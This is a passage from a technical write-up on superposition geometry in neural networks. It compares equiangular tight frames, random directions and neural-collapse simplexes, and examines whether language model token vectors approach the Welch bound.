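In three dimensions, the ETF does no better than three antipodal pairs, which also hold six features with k = 1. In seven dimensions, the ETF holds 28 features and pairs hold 14, both with k = 1. In 25 dimensions, both hold 50 features, but the ETF tolerates any three active at once, while the pairs tolerate only one. Small simplexes can also tolerate three, but eight tetrahedra plus a single feature in the last dimension hold only 33 features.

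So larger ETFs are good arrangements for this task, even though the toy model, which also has to reproduce varying amounts, prefers small simplexes.

### Typical inputs

The worst case requires an unlucky combination of active features. For a random combination, positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, and the interference grows like √k instead of k. If the overlaps have a typical size of 1/√d, the interference has a standard deviation of about √(k/d). The largest of n such values is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above zero, where log is the natural logarithm. Keeping it below a threshold of 1/2 requires

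k < d/(8 log n).

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a version of this for features that are active independently with the same probability. For a tight frame of unit vectors, their readout finds the correct active set with probability at least 1 − ε if the expected number of active features is at most

d × (1/(8 log(2n/ε)) − μ/6).

On the order of d/log n features can be active at once before they are misread, when the coherence μ is well below 1/log n. Tightness keeps the variance of the interference low, and low coherence prevents a few active features from causing a large error by themselves.

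Antipodal pairs form a tight frame, but their coherence is 1. If k random features are active in d dimensions, the probability that both members of some pair are active is about k²/(4d). With 8,192 features in 4,096 dimensions, this reaches 1% at k = 13. Two orthonormal bases with overlaps of ±1/64 between them provide the same number of features, but a normal approximation gives a failure rate of 1% only at about k = 90.

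The theorem's guarantee is weak at practical sizes. For a million Kerdock vectors in 4,096 dimensions and ε = 1%, it allows 16 active features on average, fewer than the 32 that the coherence argument guarantees for every input. For a million random directions, whose coherence is about 0.11, the formula gives a negative number, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

Examples in small dimensions can also mislead. Ivanitskiy and colleagues plot an input with six active features in the ETF of 50 vectors in 25 dimensions. This is twice the worst-case limit, yet a threshold of 6/7 recovers all six. No inactive feature can exceed that threshold, because its six overlaps of size 1/7 add up to at most 6/7. But to exceed it, each active feature needs a positive overlap with at least three of the other five. If the signs were independent, fewer than 6% of sets of six would meet this condition, although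 a lower threshold would work somewhat more often.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, find the exact threshold for random Gaussian directions and a random set of k active features, in the limit where k and n/k both grow. The lowest active reading is about √(2 log k) standard deviations below 1, and the highest inactive reading is about √(2 log(n−k)) above 0. The two don't cross if

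d > k (√(2 log k) + √(2 log(n−k)))².

Above this width, one bias shared by all features almost always recovers the active set, and below it every shared bias almost always fails. When log k is much smaller than log n, the required width is about 2k log n. Fixing the threshold at 1/2 quadruples this to 8k log n. A higher threshold works better because far more inactive features could cross it than active features could fall below it.

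For a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a normal approximation shows that about 46 features can be active at once with a failure rate of 1% if the threshold is the best possible, and about 32 if it is 1/2.

Graded features behave similarly. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, lets the amounts lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Without noise, a tied linear readout has an error below ε for every feature, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

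d ≥ 2k log(2n/δ)/ε².

For ε = 1/2, the constant is again 8. The probability is over directions drawn at random after fixing the active set, so the same directions can fail on other sets. In simulations with 40,000 trials per setting, a normal approximation predicted the failure rate more accurately as failures became rarer.

Features in real text don't occur at random. If features that often occur together also overlap positively, the interference can grow in proportion to k, as in the worst case. Li and colleagues study a readout that computes whether both features of each pair are active. They show that the width it needs grows like k² log n if the active set can depend on the directions.

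### Separate readout vectors

With a tied linear readout, the total squared error for n independent features of variance σ² in d dimensions is at least σ²n(n−d)/d. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout with separate vectors reduces the error to σ²(n−d), which is smaller by a factor of n/d when the features form a tight frame.

Most of that improvement doesn't help to tell active features from inactive ones. For a tight frame, the best readout vectors are the feature directions multiplied by d/n. This scaling shrinks every reading towards zero, which lowers the squared error but leaves the ratio of signal to interference unchanged.

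Borobia and colleagues remove this effect by scaling each readout vector so that it returns its own feature at full strength. The mean squared interference is then at least (n−d)/(d(n−1)), the square of the Welch bound, for any linear readout. They also give the best one. If the directions span the space, let

h_i = w_i^T (WW^T)⁻¹ w_i.

The best readout vector for feature i is (WW^T)⁻¹w_i / h_i, and its squared overlaps with the other features sum to 1/h_i − 1. The h_i always sum to d, so the total interference is smallest when they are equal. For unit vectors that form a tight frame, the best readout vector is w_i itself, so a separate readout helps only when the frame isn't tight.

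### The width that linear access requires

Garg and colleagues study the worst case for all linear readouts, tied or not. They require the error to be below ε on every input with at most k active features, each with a value between −1 and 1.

A width of order k² log n is enough, because random directions in a space of that width have coherence below ε/k. The error from k active features is then less than ε. Garg and colleagues also prove that a width of order (k²/log k) × log(n/k) is necessary.

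1. Put the overlaps between readout vectors and feature directions into an n-by-n matrix. Its rank is at most d and its diagonal entries are close to 1.
2. By Alon's theorem on matrices close to the identity, if d is too small, every group of about n/(4k) features contains a pair whose interference exceeds ε/k.
3. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, implies that there must then be many such pairs. Some readout vector therefore has interference above ε/k from at least 2k other features.
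4. At least k of these have the same sign. If they are all active, their combined interference exceeds ε.

Adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't avoid the near-quadratic growth. ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if it separates active from inactive inputs, a plain threshold does too. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for thresholds with features that are 0 or 1, provided k is less than √n. The ReLU in the toy model lowers the average error on sparse inputs, which is different from separating active from inactive inputs.

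### Sparse optimisation

A decoder can do better by estimating all features together. Basis pursuit, a standard method in compressed sensing, picks the amounts x with the smallest total absolute value among those that would produce the observed activations. With suitable directions, including random ones, it exactly recovers every input with at most k active features when the width is of order k log(n/k).

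| Decoder | Inputs it must read correctly | Width needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, tied or untied | all with at most k active features | at least order (k²/log k) log(n/k); order k² log n is enough |
| Linear with bias and ReLU | all with at most k active features, amounts 0 or 1 | same orders |
| Tied, threshold 1/2, random directions | typical, amounts 0 or 1 | about 8k log n |
| Tied, best shared threshold, random directions | typical, amounts 0 or 1, log k much smaller than log n | about 2k log n |
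| Basis pursuit | all with at most k active features | order k log(n/k) is enough |

Basis pursuit requires solving an optimisation problem for each input, which a single ReLU layer cannot generally do. Several layers might approximate it, and Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement a related iterative algorithm.

For typical inputs, the advantage of optimisation over a simple readout can disappear. Li and colleagues compare their result with known results for the Lasso, a related optimisation method, which needs a width of about 2k log(n−k) to recover the active set. When log k is much smaller than log n, a simple readout with a well-chosen threshold needs the same width to first order. Optimisation helps more when features are less sparse or the active set is unfavourable.

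### What an ETF gains over random directions

In an ETF with many more vectors than dimensions, about √d/2 features can be active at once in the worst case before any are misread, where d is the number of dimensions. For n random Gaussian directions, Ivanitskiy and colleagues consider the largest k for which each feature's k−1 largest absolute overlaps with other features sum to less than its squared length. If n ≥ d ≥ 100, this k is between about ½√(d/log(40n²)) and 3.4√d with probability at least 90%. The worst-case limit for these directions is at least k/2, rounded down, and at most k.

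For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, these bounds put the worst-case limit anywhere between 2 and 215. The exact test, with a normal approximation for the overlaps, gives 6 or 7. A million Kerdock vectors, whose coherence is almost as low as an ETF's would be, have a limit of 32. Careful arrangement therefore allows about five times as many features to be active safely.

For typical inputs, the gain depends on the number of features per dimension. The mean squared overlap of random unit vectors is 1/d, compared with (n−d)/(d(n−1)) for a tight frame. The ratio is

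(n−1)/(n−d).

With two features per dimension, random directions have twice the interference variance of an ETF, so an ETF allows about twice as many active features at the same noise level. The same is true of any other tight frame of unit vectors. With 245 features per dimension, as in the Kerdock example, the advantage over random directions is 0.4%.

Even this advantage mostly disappears with a better readout. Borobia and colleagues measured seven sets of random directions, with 4.5 to 85 features per dimension. With the best linear readout for each set, the mean squared interference was at most 0.05% above the minimum.

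## Do classifiers and toy models form simplexes for the same reason?

Interference adds up when several features are active at once, but an image in a standard classification dataset has only one label. The last layer of a classifier therefore never has to hold the sum of two class means. The toy model regularly has to hold sums of feature directions, and it differs from a classifier in several other ways:

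| | Image classifier | Toy model of superposition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is packed | a mean and a weight vector for each class | a direction for each feature |
| n and d | usually fewer classes than dimensions | more features than dimensions |
| Active items per input | exactly one, always at full strength | a varying number, in varying amounts |
| Activations | close to free for each training image | always the weighted sum Wx |
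| Loss | cross-entropy, which depends on differences between scores | squared error, which depends on each reading |
| Readout | separate weights, which become proportional to the class means | tied by design |
| Bias | no effect if it is equal for all classes | usually negative, to cancel positive interference |
| Negative overlap | lowers the scores of wrong classes | harmless if one of the two features is active, an error if both are |

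### Three items and three dimensions

With three items and three dimensions, the vectors can be orthogonal, but a classifier has a lower loss if they form a triangle. Suppose the vectors have length 1, the readout is tied and the scores are the inner products multiplied by 4. The correct class then outscores each wrong class by 4 if the vectors are orthogonal and by 4 × 1.5 = 6 if they form a triangle. Lu and Steinerberger's formula gives a loss per example of log(1 + 2e^(−4)) = 0.0360 for orthogonal vectors and log(1 + 2e^(−6)) = 0.0049 for the triangle. Their theorem implies that the triangle is best at every scale, even though it leaves one dimension unused.

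Orthogonal vectors do worse because a third of each one's squared length comes from their average, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which adds the same amount to every score. Subtracting the average and stretching the vectors back to length 1 produces the triangle and increases the lead by half. The triangle does better only because length is limited. Orthogonal vectors with a scale of 6 would have the same loss as the triangle with a scale of 4.

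In the toy model, only orthogonal vectors reconstruct every input:

1. When feature i alone is active in the amount t, output i must equal t for every t between 0 and 1. This requires ‖w_i‖ = 1 and b_i = 0.
2. All other outputs must be zero on these inputs, so no overlap can be positive.
3. When features i and j are both fully active and the rest are off, output i is ReLU(1 + ⟨w_i, w_j⟩). It must equal 1, so no overlap can be negative either.

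The triangle fails the third condition because it turns (1, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 0). If features sometimes occur together, the triangle is therefore useful to the toy model only when the model has fewer than three dimensions.

The next table adds an irregular arrangement of three vectors in the plane, separated by angles of 100, 120 and 140 degrees. The toy model has no bias here, and active features have the value 1.

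| Arrangement | Classifier loss at scale 4 | Toy error, one active feature | Toy error, two active features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orthogonal | 0.0360 | 0 | 0 |
| 100°, 120° and 140° | 0.0083 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Triangle | 0.0049 | 0 | 0.50 |

This comparison doesn't always hold for trained networks. In classifiers with a ReLU before the last layer, the raw class means are orthogonal at best and form a simplex only after centring. *Empirical Study of Observable Sets in Multiclass Quantum Classification* (2026) uses this effect of centring to treat neural collapse in quantum and classical classifiers as equivalent.

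Shi and colleagues describe another exception, from experiments by Stevinson and others on a classifier with a linear bottleneck. When the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes, the learned class directions became orthogonal. This network's activations were a linear function of the input, so the theorem about free activations doesn't apply.

Features in a toy model can also share a neuron even when each could have its own direction. Shi and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others in which several features end up on one neuron by chance at the start of training, and a sparsity penalty keeps them there.

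### Exactly one active feature

Only the third condition above rules out negative overlaps, and it concerns inputs with two active features. If every input has exactly one active feature, the toy model becomes a classification problem. Suppose that the active feature always has the amount 1. The input is then a list with a single 1, just like a class label, and its activation vector is w_i, which training can place anywhere. The error is zero if

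‖w_i‖² + b_i = 1, and ⟨w_i, w_j⟩ + b_i ≤ 0 for every j ≠ i.

All three arrangements in the table satisfy this with zero bias. But a very small penalty on the squared length of the vectors is enough to single out the simplex. Subtracting the second condition from the first gives ‖w_i‖² − ⟨w_i, w_j⟩ ≥ 1. Adding this up over all ordered pairs, with U as the sum of the vectors, gives

n(‖w_1‖² + … + ‖w_n‖²) − ‖U‖² ≥ n(n−1).

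The total squared length is therefore at least n−1. To reach this minimum, the vectors must sum to zero and every inequality must be an equality. Then ⟨w_i, w_j⟩ equals both ‖w_i‖² − 1 and ‖w_j‖² − 1, so all lengths are equal, and so are all inner products. The vectors therefore form a simplex, which fits in d dimensions if n is at most d+1. Each vector has squared length (n−1)/n, and each bias is 1/n.

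A classifier has the same optimum. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that the squared loss of the unconstrained features model is zero when the weight vectors form a simplex, the activations are suitable positive multiples of them and the biases are equal and positive. The toy model's solution meets these conditions. Its score is (n−1)/n + 1/n = 1 for the active feature and −1/n + 1/n = 0 for every other, so the ReLU leaves the scores unchanged. In this special case, the toy model and the classifier both form a simplex because it separates the items with the shortest vectors.

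Classifiers and toy models differ again if the feature's amount varies. Chen and colleagues studied the toy model with exactly one active feature, whose amount is uniform between 0 and 1. The first two conditions then apply in full, so zero error requires unit vectors and no bias. The orthogonal vectors, the irregular arrangement and the triangle all qualify, and a length penalty can't favor one over another because all their vectors have the same length. This version of the toy model therefore has a range of best shapes, while cross-entropy has only one.

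### One active feature and more than d+1 items

Suppose again that the amount is always 1, and that n is too large for a simplex. If all the vectors have the same length and s is the largest cosine between any two, the shortest vectors with zero error have

‖w‖² = 1/(1−s) and b = −s/(1−s).

Keeping the vectors short therefore means making the largest signed overlap as small as possible, which is the definition of a spherical code. In the plane, the solution is a regular polygon, as it is for a classifier:

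| Items in the plane | Largest cosine | Squared length | Bias | Classifier's margin with unit vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.309 | 1.447 | −0.447 | 0.691 |
| 30 | 0.978 | 45.8 | −44.8 | 0.022 |

The margin is the reciprocal of the squared length. As the polygon gains vertices, the toy model needs longer vectors and the classifier needs a lower temperature, by the same factor. In any dimension d, the best bias is positive for up to d+1 items, zero for d+2 to 2d items, and negative for more than 2d.

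Large polygons work only if the amounts are fixed. With 30 features, a feature present in amount t produces a reading of 45.8t − 44.8, which is positive only when t is above about 0.98. For uniform amounts, Chen and colleagues conjecture that a regular polygon with more than eight features is a critical point of the loss only if the number of features is a multiple of four.

With between d+2 and 2d items in d dimensions, several arrangements have no positive overlaps, and which one is best depends on different factors in the two problems. For example, six items in four dimensions can form two orthogonal triangles, or a tetrahedron and an antipodal pair orthogonal to it. Both arrangements have zero error in the toy model when one feature is active. For a classifier, the better arrangement depends on the temperature. In the toy model, it depends on the error from occasional inputs with two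 active features. If each feature is active with a small probability p, always has the value 1 when active, and there is no bias, the triangles have the lower error, 3p² against 3.33p². If active features instead take values uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the tetrahedron and pair have the lower error, 0.70p² against 0.75p².

### Memorized examples

A toy model's task can also become classification when there is little training data. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the usual toy model on a fixed set of T examples instead of an endless supply. The data had 10,000 features, each active with probability 0.001, and most experiments used only two hidden dimensions. They rescaled every example to length 1.

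When T was small, the model stored the training examples themselves. Their activation vectors formed a regular polygon with T corners, while the feature directions looked disordered.

The calculation with one active item explains why this works. An example has about ten active features out of 10,000, so about 99% of pairs have none in common. Suppose that no two examples share a feature, and choose an activation vector h_i for each example i. If feature f occurs in example i in the amount a, set its direction to a·h_i and its bias to −βa, with the same β for all features. The activation vector for example i is then h_i, because the squares of its amounts add up to 1. When example j is the input, the output for feature f is

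a × ReLU(⟨h_i, h_j⟩ − β).

This is the toy model again, with T items in place of 10,000 features and exactly one item active at full strength. A large enough polygon with the right β reproduces every example exactly. Henighan and colleagues note that the model can memorize any number of orthonormal examples this way with unlimited numerical precision. Rescaling to length 1 matters because it fixes each item's strength.

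With about 5,000 or more examples, the model instead represented five of the real features as a pentagon and largely ignored the others. Between the two regimes, the geometry was irregular, and the loss on new data rose before it fell. Adam Jermyn replicated the three regimes, but with transitions at about 100 and 20,000 examples rather than about 700 and 5,000.

Jermyn also found that models with very different sparsities switched to real features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the data, although the pattern was less clean in more than two dimensions. Changing the weight decay didn't affect when they switched. In another run, with 30,000 examples, Jermyn repeated one example five times. The model represented that example at one corner of the pentagon and real features at the other four.

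The architecture and the loss were the same throughout, so the data alone determined which items the model packed. However, memorization in this experiment isn't neural collapse in the full sense, because each example is its own class and there is no variation within classes to disappear.

### Images with several labels

A classifier trained on images with several labels, such as a cat and a dog, has several active items per input, like the toy model. *Neural Collapse in Multi-label Learning with Pick-all-label Loss* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens to the simplex in this case. The paper's loss adds up the ordinary cross-entropy for each correct label, so for an image with two labels it is lowest when each gets a probability of 1/2.

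They prove a version of neural collapse for free activations with a penalty on length, when d is at least n−1 and all label sets of the same size have the same number of images. The weight vectors form a simplex. The activations of images with a single label k collapse to a multiple of w_k, and those of images with a set S of m labels collapse to

h = C_m × (the sum of w_k over all labels k in S),

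where the positive number C_m depends only on how many labels there are. The mean for "cat and dog" is therefore a scaled average of the means for "cat" and "dog". Apart from the scale, this is the toy model's formula h = Wx. The toy model has the sum built in, whereas here the activations could be anything and the sum is the best choice.

So the simplex still forms when several items are active, even if there is room for orthogonal vectors. With unit weight vectors and C_m = 1, each correct label scores (n−m)/(n−1) and each wrong label scores −m/(n−1). The difference is n/(n−1) however many labels are present, compared with 1 for orthogonal vectors.

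With three classes and the correct labels 1 and 2, the classifier's scores are (0.5, 0.5, −1), the same as the toy model's readings for (1, 1, 0) before the ReLU. These values are an error for the toy model, because the first two should be 1, but they are good scores for the classifier, because the correct labels tie and both lead the wrong one by 1.5. Negative overlap lowers all the scores together, which squared error penalizes but cross-entropy does not. The shape therefore depends on the loss as well as the number of active items.

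As in the toy model, only the set of all n labels is a problem, because its weight vectors sum to zero, and the theorem excludes that set.

Li and colleagues tested the theory on versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which images had one or two labels, using four network architectures, and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. For each pair of labels, they measured the angle between the pair's mean and the sum of the two single-label means, then divided it by the average angle over all such combinations. This ratio approached zero during training, as did the usual measures of collapse. The pattern held even when some pairs were much rarer than others, as long as the single-label classes were balanced.

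Li and colleagues conjectured that the scaled average would still hold when single-label classes are unbalanced. *How Label Imbalance Shapes Geometry* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that it generally doesn't. The mean for a set of labels is still a combination of single-label directions, but the weights depend on how often each label occurs. The weights are equal only if the labels are suitably balanced and symmetric. The supporting experiments used synthetic label distributions.

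### One phenomenon or two?

Ivanitskiy and colleagues consider neural collapse distinct from superposition "despite certain qualitative similarities", but they don't argue the point at length. One contrast is visible in their discussion, where the collapsed solution has a positive bias and trained toy models have slightly negative ones. This is weak evidence for two separate phenomena, because the calculation with one active item gives a positive bias when the items fit into a simplex and a negative bias when there are more than 2d of them.

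The stronger reason to treat the two cases separately is that the toy model must recover the amounts of several features at once, so any overlap between features increases its error. It forms a simplex only because it has too few dimensions to make the features orthogonal. In a classifier, the simplex is the best arrangement even when there are enough dimensions to make the classes orthogonal, as in most of the original experiments on neural collapse.

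Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, come closer to connecting the settings where ETFs occur, but they only mention neural collapse and quantum measurements in passing as other examples. In their toy models, with 1,000 features in 10 to 100 dimensions, the directions of the more important features resembled an ETF, with squared overlaps that varied less than those of random vectors. They attribute this to the bias, which can cancel interference more easily if the largest overlap is small.

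Both that shape and that explanation differ from neural collapse. About d²/2 features belonged to the group that resembled an ETF, while a simplex has at most d+1 vectors. The explanation is also incomplete. On average, one feature was active at a time, so the ReLU removed much of the negative interference without help from the bias. This favours keeping the largest positive overlap small, whereas in an ETF the positive and negative overlaps are equal in size.

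Treating classes as features gives a more substantial link. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which a bottleneck gave the classifier fewer dimensions than classes, and they counted the overlap between class directions as interference. The small input changes that caused errors closely matched those predicted from the class directions, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When they widened the bottleneck to one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Liu and colleagues similarly treat each token in a language model's vocabulary as a feature.

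By this definition, a classifier with more classes than dimensions is in superposition whatever its loss, though the loss still affects how its vectors are arranged. A language model's output layer has far more tokens than dimensions, much as a toy model has more features than dimensions, but it is trained like an image classifier, with a cross-entropy loss that compares the scores with one another. The toy model is a closer match for the activations inside the network, if later layers need to read the amounts of several features from the same vector.

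## Do trained language models approach the Welch bound, and would it matter?

If training spread out the token vectors in a language model's output layer as well as possible, their overlaps would be close to the Welch bound. Liu and colleagues measured average overlaps of about this size in four families of models, but random vectors have almost the same average overlap. The researchers propose that such overlaps explain why wider models have a lower loss.

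### A toy model with adjustable superposition

The loss of a language model falls roughly as a power of its size, a relationship called a scaling law. Liu and colleagues studied how width contributes to this by varying the number of dimensions in the toy models described in the previous section. Some runs used 10,240 features and up to 1,024 dimensions. In most runs, feature i was active with a probability p_i proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α makes the frequencies less even. Each active feature had an amount between 0 and 2.

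Weight decay determined how many features the model stored. Under strong decay, which shrinks all the vectors, the model kept about d features and dropped the rest. Liu and colleagues also used negative decay, which pulls every vector towards length 1, and the model then stored nearly all the features. The runs with negative decay show what happens under strong superposition, but not that training would always produce it.

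When the model drops features, its loss is about 4/3 times their total frequency, because the square of an active feature's value averages 4/3. If the model keeps the d most frequent features and α is above 1, this total is proportional to 1/d^(α−1). The loss is a power of d only because the frequencies follow a power law.

When the model stores nearly every feature, the loss comes from interference and depends on the squared overlaps, which average about 1/d. The loss was roughly proportional to 1/d for very different distributions of the feature frequencies p_i. Fitting it as 1/d^a gave a = 1.01 when p_i fell exponentially with i, 1.0 when it fell as a power of i, and 0.89 when it fell linearly. Raising the average number of active features raised the loss in proportion but did not change the exponent.

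Very uneven frequencies gave a larger exponent, about 2(α−1). Liu and colleagues conjecture that the d²/2 most frequent features get well-separated directions and that the others cause most of the loss. The total frequency of features beyond rank d²/2 is proportional to 1/d^(2(α−1)), which matches that exponent.

The evidence for this favoured group comes from the lengths of the vectors. They fell into two clusters, one above 1 and one below, and the longer vectors belonged to the more frequent features. The longer vectors are the ETF-like group described in the previous section, and their number, about d²/2, is close to Gerzon's limit for a real ETF. Their squared overlaps averaged about 1/d, as in a large ETF. For random unit vectors, the variance of the squared overlaps is

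2(d−1) / (d²(d+2)).

In the ETF-like group, the variance was close to zero when frequencies were even, as in an ETF, but higher than for random vectors when frequencies were very uneven. The low variance is much better evidence of an ETF-like arrangement than the average of 1/d, because random vectors also have that average. Liu and colleagues note that the arrangement hardly affects the exponent, so their explanation of scaling doesn't require ETFs.

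### The proposed link to scaling laws

Liu and colleagues then treated each token of a language model as a feature and examined the output matrices of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. No token had a zero vector, so by the toy model's criterion these models store all their tokens. After scaling every vector to length 1, they found that the mean squared overlap was roughly 1/d. They didn't fit a line to the points because the points were too noisy.

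They also measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

loss = C/d^a + a constant,

with the same C and a everywhere and a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text. The best exponent was a = 0.91 ± 0.04. The Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to find the best balance between model size and data, give a similar figure. Their number of parameters grows as d^2.52 and their loss falls with the 0.35th power of that number, so the exponent for width is about 0.88.

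The toy model uses squared error and language models use cross-entropy, so the argument needs a further step. Suppose the correct token is i, its weight vector has length r, and the last-layer activation is w_i/r. The loss is then

log(1 + the sum over j ≠ i of e^(⟨w_i, w_j⟩/r − r)).

Expanding this for small overlaps gives a term

½ e^(−r) × (the sum over j ≠ i of (⟨w_i, w_j⟩/r)²),

which is proportional to 1/d if r doesn't depend on the width. In the models that Liu and colleagues measured, the average length indeed varied little with width.

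The expansion is rough. It treats n·e^(−r) as small, which requires r to be above log n, or 10.8 for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. In 768 dimensions, a typical value of ⟨w_i, w_j⟩/r is then at least 0.39, and the largest values are several times that. In the formula, the loss also falls to zero as r grows. Liu and colleagues suggest that r stays limited because a text often has several plausible continuations, but they don't derive the limit.

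The effects of width and depth are also hard to separate, because larger models usually have more of both. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exponent near 1 would appear if the loss due to limited depth followed the same law. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fits the losses of the Pythia models with one term for training time, one proportional to 1/width and one proportional to 1/depth. The fit is good, but it isolates the effect of width by subtracting the fitted effect of depth, and only a few Pythia models have the same number of layers but different widths.

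An exponent near 1 could also have other explanations. Some theories predict a loss proportional to 1/width because many parameters do the same job and their errors average out. Liu and colleagues reply that this applies to models with more parameters than they need, and they think language models have no such excess. They also call their treatment of tokens as features naive. If tokens were the only features, the loss due to width would vanish once d reached the vocabulary size, but a model with more features than tokens would keep improving past that point.

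The theory also does not cover training time. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) studies this with another small model. Without superposition, how fast that model's loss falls depends on the statistics of the data, much as the effect of width does in the toy model that drops features.

The most direct test of whether overlap affects loss would be to change the overlaps in a language model while keeping its width fixed. Liu and colleagues compared models of different sizes, so they showed only that overlap and loss both fall as width grows.

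### Random vectors have nearly the same average overlap

Random unit vectors in d dimensions have a mean squared overlap of 1/d, because the squares of a unit vector's d coordinates sum to 1 and have equal expected values.

For 50,257 tokens in 768 dimensions, as in the smallest GPT-2, the comparison is:

| | Mean squared overlap | Largest absolute overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower bound | 0.001282 | 0.036 |
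| Random unit vectors | 0.001302 | about 0.22 |

The mean squared overlap of random vectors is only about 1.5% above the minimum, and random vectors in 780 dimensions would match the minimum for 768. So if the loss from interference is proportional to the mean squared overlap, as Liu and colleagues argue, arranging GPT-2's token vectors perfectly instead of randomly would reduce that loss as much as adding 12 dimensions.

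The largest overlap is a more demanding test, since for random vectors it is about six times the Welch bound. No set of this size can reach the bound exactly, because the inverse of the coherence would have to be an odd integer, and here it would be 27.9. In 768 dimensions, the smallest odd integer that works in the formula for n is 29, so a real ETF has at most 8,837 vectors.

An average over all pairs is also a poor measure of how the vectors of common tokens are arranged. Liu and colleagues found that token frequencies are roughly proportional to 1/rank. On that assumption, the 1,000 most common of 50,257 tokens make up about 66% of the text, but only 0.04% of all pairs consist of two such tokens. Training could have arranged the vectors of these tokens very well or very badly with almost no effect on the average.

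### The overlaps in real embeddings

A language model's input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network, are usually random before training and therefore nearly orthogonal. *Representational Capacity* (2026) compares these embeddings across dozens of models and finds that training largely preserves their near-orthogonality. The embeddings are structured differently in models that use one matrix for both input and output.

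*LLaCO* (2026), a paper on generating text by diffusion, measured the cosine similarity of input embeddings in eight recent models, comparing 4,096 random tokens from each with the rest of its vocabulary. The mean cosine ranged from 0.016 to 0.030 across the models. These values are small but all positive, which means the vectors share a common direction.

Even a weak common direction takes the vectors well away from a tight frame. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, random vectors have a mean squared overlap of 0.00024. If a model of this width has input embeddings with a mean cosine of 0.016, their common direction contributes at least the square of that, 0.00026, to their mean squared overlap. The parts of the embeddings outside the common direction add at least about as much again, so the total is at least about twice the random value.

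For an output matrix, this excess might come from a component shared by all the weight vectors, which doesn't affect the probabilities. If the input embeddings are separate, two models can therefore make identical predictions but have different mean squared overlaps. Subtracting the average weight vector before computing the overlaps would remove this ambiguity.

The embeddings that *LLaCO* examined also contain a few close neighbours among many nearly orthogonal vectors. *LLaCO* counts neighbours with cosines above 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.3 is 19 standard deviations from zero, so it practically never occurs by chance. In coherence, these trained embeddings are further from the Welch bound than random vectors are.

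These departures from randomness carry information about language. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) measured the distances between the same 20,000 tokens in different models and correlated them across models. The distances were strongly correlated for most models of the same family, even when their dimensions differed. Independent random vectors would show no such correlation, and in an ETF every pair of tokens would be equally close to orthogonal. The result fits the earlier observation that tokens with the same probability in every context should have the same output vector.

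### A bound for separate readout vectors

The mean squared overlap in a Gram matrix describes a tied readout, but the bound of Borobia and colleagues also covers separate readout vectors, provided each returns its own feature at full strength. The proof uses the n-by-n matrix M = V^T W, where V is the matrix of readout vectors. M has ones on its diagonal and rank at most d.

Let P be the projection onto the space that the columns of M span. Then PM = M, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied entry by entry, gives

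n² = (trace of PM)² ≤ ‖P‖² ‖M‖² ≤ d‖M‖².

Removing the n diagonal ones from ‖M‖² and dividing by n(n−1) gives the same minimum, (n−d)/(d(n−1)), as for a tied readout.

Shrinking the readout vectors can bring interference below the Welch bound. Borobia and colleagues give the example of the three vectors at 120 degrees, read with copies of themselves shrunk to 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20 of their length. The largest interference is then 1/20, a tenth of the Welch bound of 1/2. But each feature's own reading shrinks by the same factor, so the interference relative to that reading is still 1/2.

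How close a set of directions can come to the bound depends on the numbers h_i = w_i^T (WW^T)⁻¹ w_i from the formula for the best linear readout. Borobia and colleagues call h_i the leverage of feature i. It is 1 if w_i lies outside the span of the other directions, and small if the others already cover its direction well. The ratio of the smallest achievable interference to the bound is

R = (d/(n(n−d))) × (1/h_1 + … + 1/h_n − n).

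With c = d/n for the average leverage, Borobia and colleagues rewrite the excess as

1/h_1 + … + 1/h_n − n²/d = the sum over i of (h_i − c)²/(c² h_i).

The right-hand side is zero only if all leverages are equal, so the distance from the bound measures how uneven the leverages are. Features with small leverage count most because of the division by h_i.

Two vectors at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1) have leverages 1/2, 1/2 and 1, which gives R = 4/3. The triangle's three vectors all have leverage 2/3, which gives R = 1. But R = 1 doesn't prove that an arrangement is good. Several copies of one orthonormal basis also have equal leverages, yet no decoder can tell the copies apart.

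### Forty released matrices

Borobia and colleagues computed R for 40 released matrices. Twenty-four were decoders of sparse autoencoders, whose columns are estimates of a language model's feature directions. The other 16 were output matrices of the feed-forward layers in LFM2.5-350M, a model that combines convolutions with attention. The matrices had 576 to 4,096 dimensions, with 4.5 to 85 vectors per dimension. Borobia and colleagues scaled all vectors to length 1 before the comparison.

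| Directions | R |
| --- | --- |
| Random, same shapes (7 sets) | 1.0000 to 1.0005 |
| Released matrices (40) | 1.0055 to 1.2018 |
| Autoencoders for a randomly initialised model (10 layers) | 1.0038 to 1.0065 |

Every released matrix was further from the Welch bound than the same number of random directions in the same dimension. A ratio of 1.01 is therefore not evidence that training found a nearly optimal arrangement, because random directions are slightly closer to the bound.

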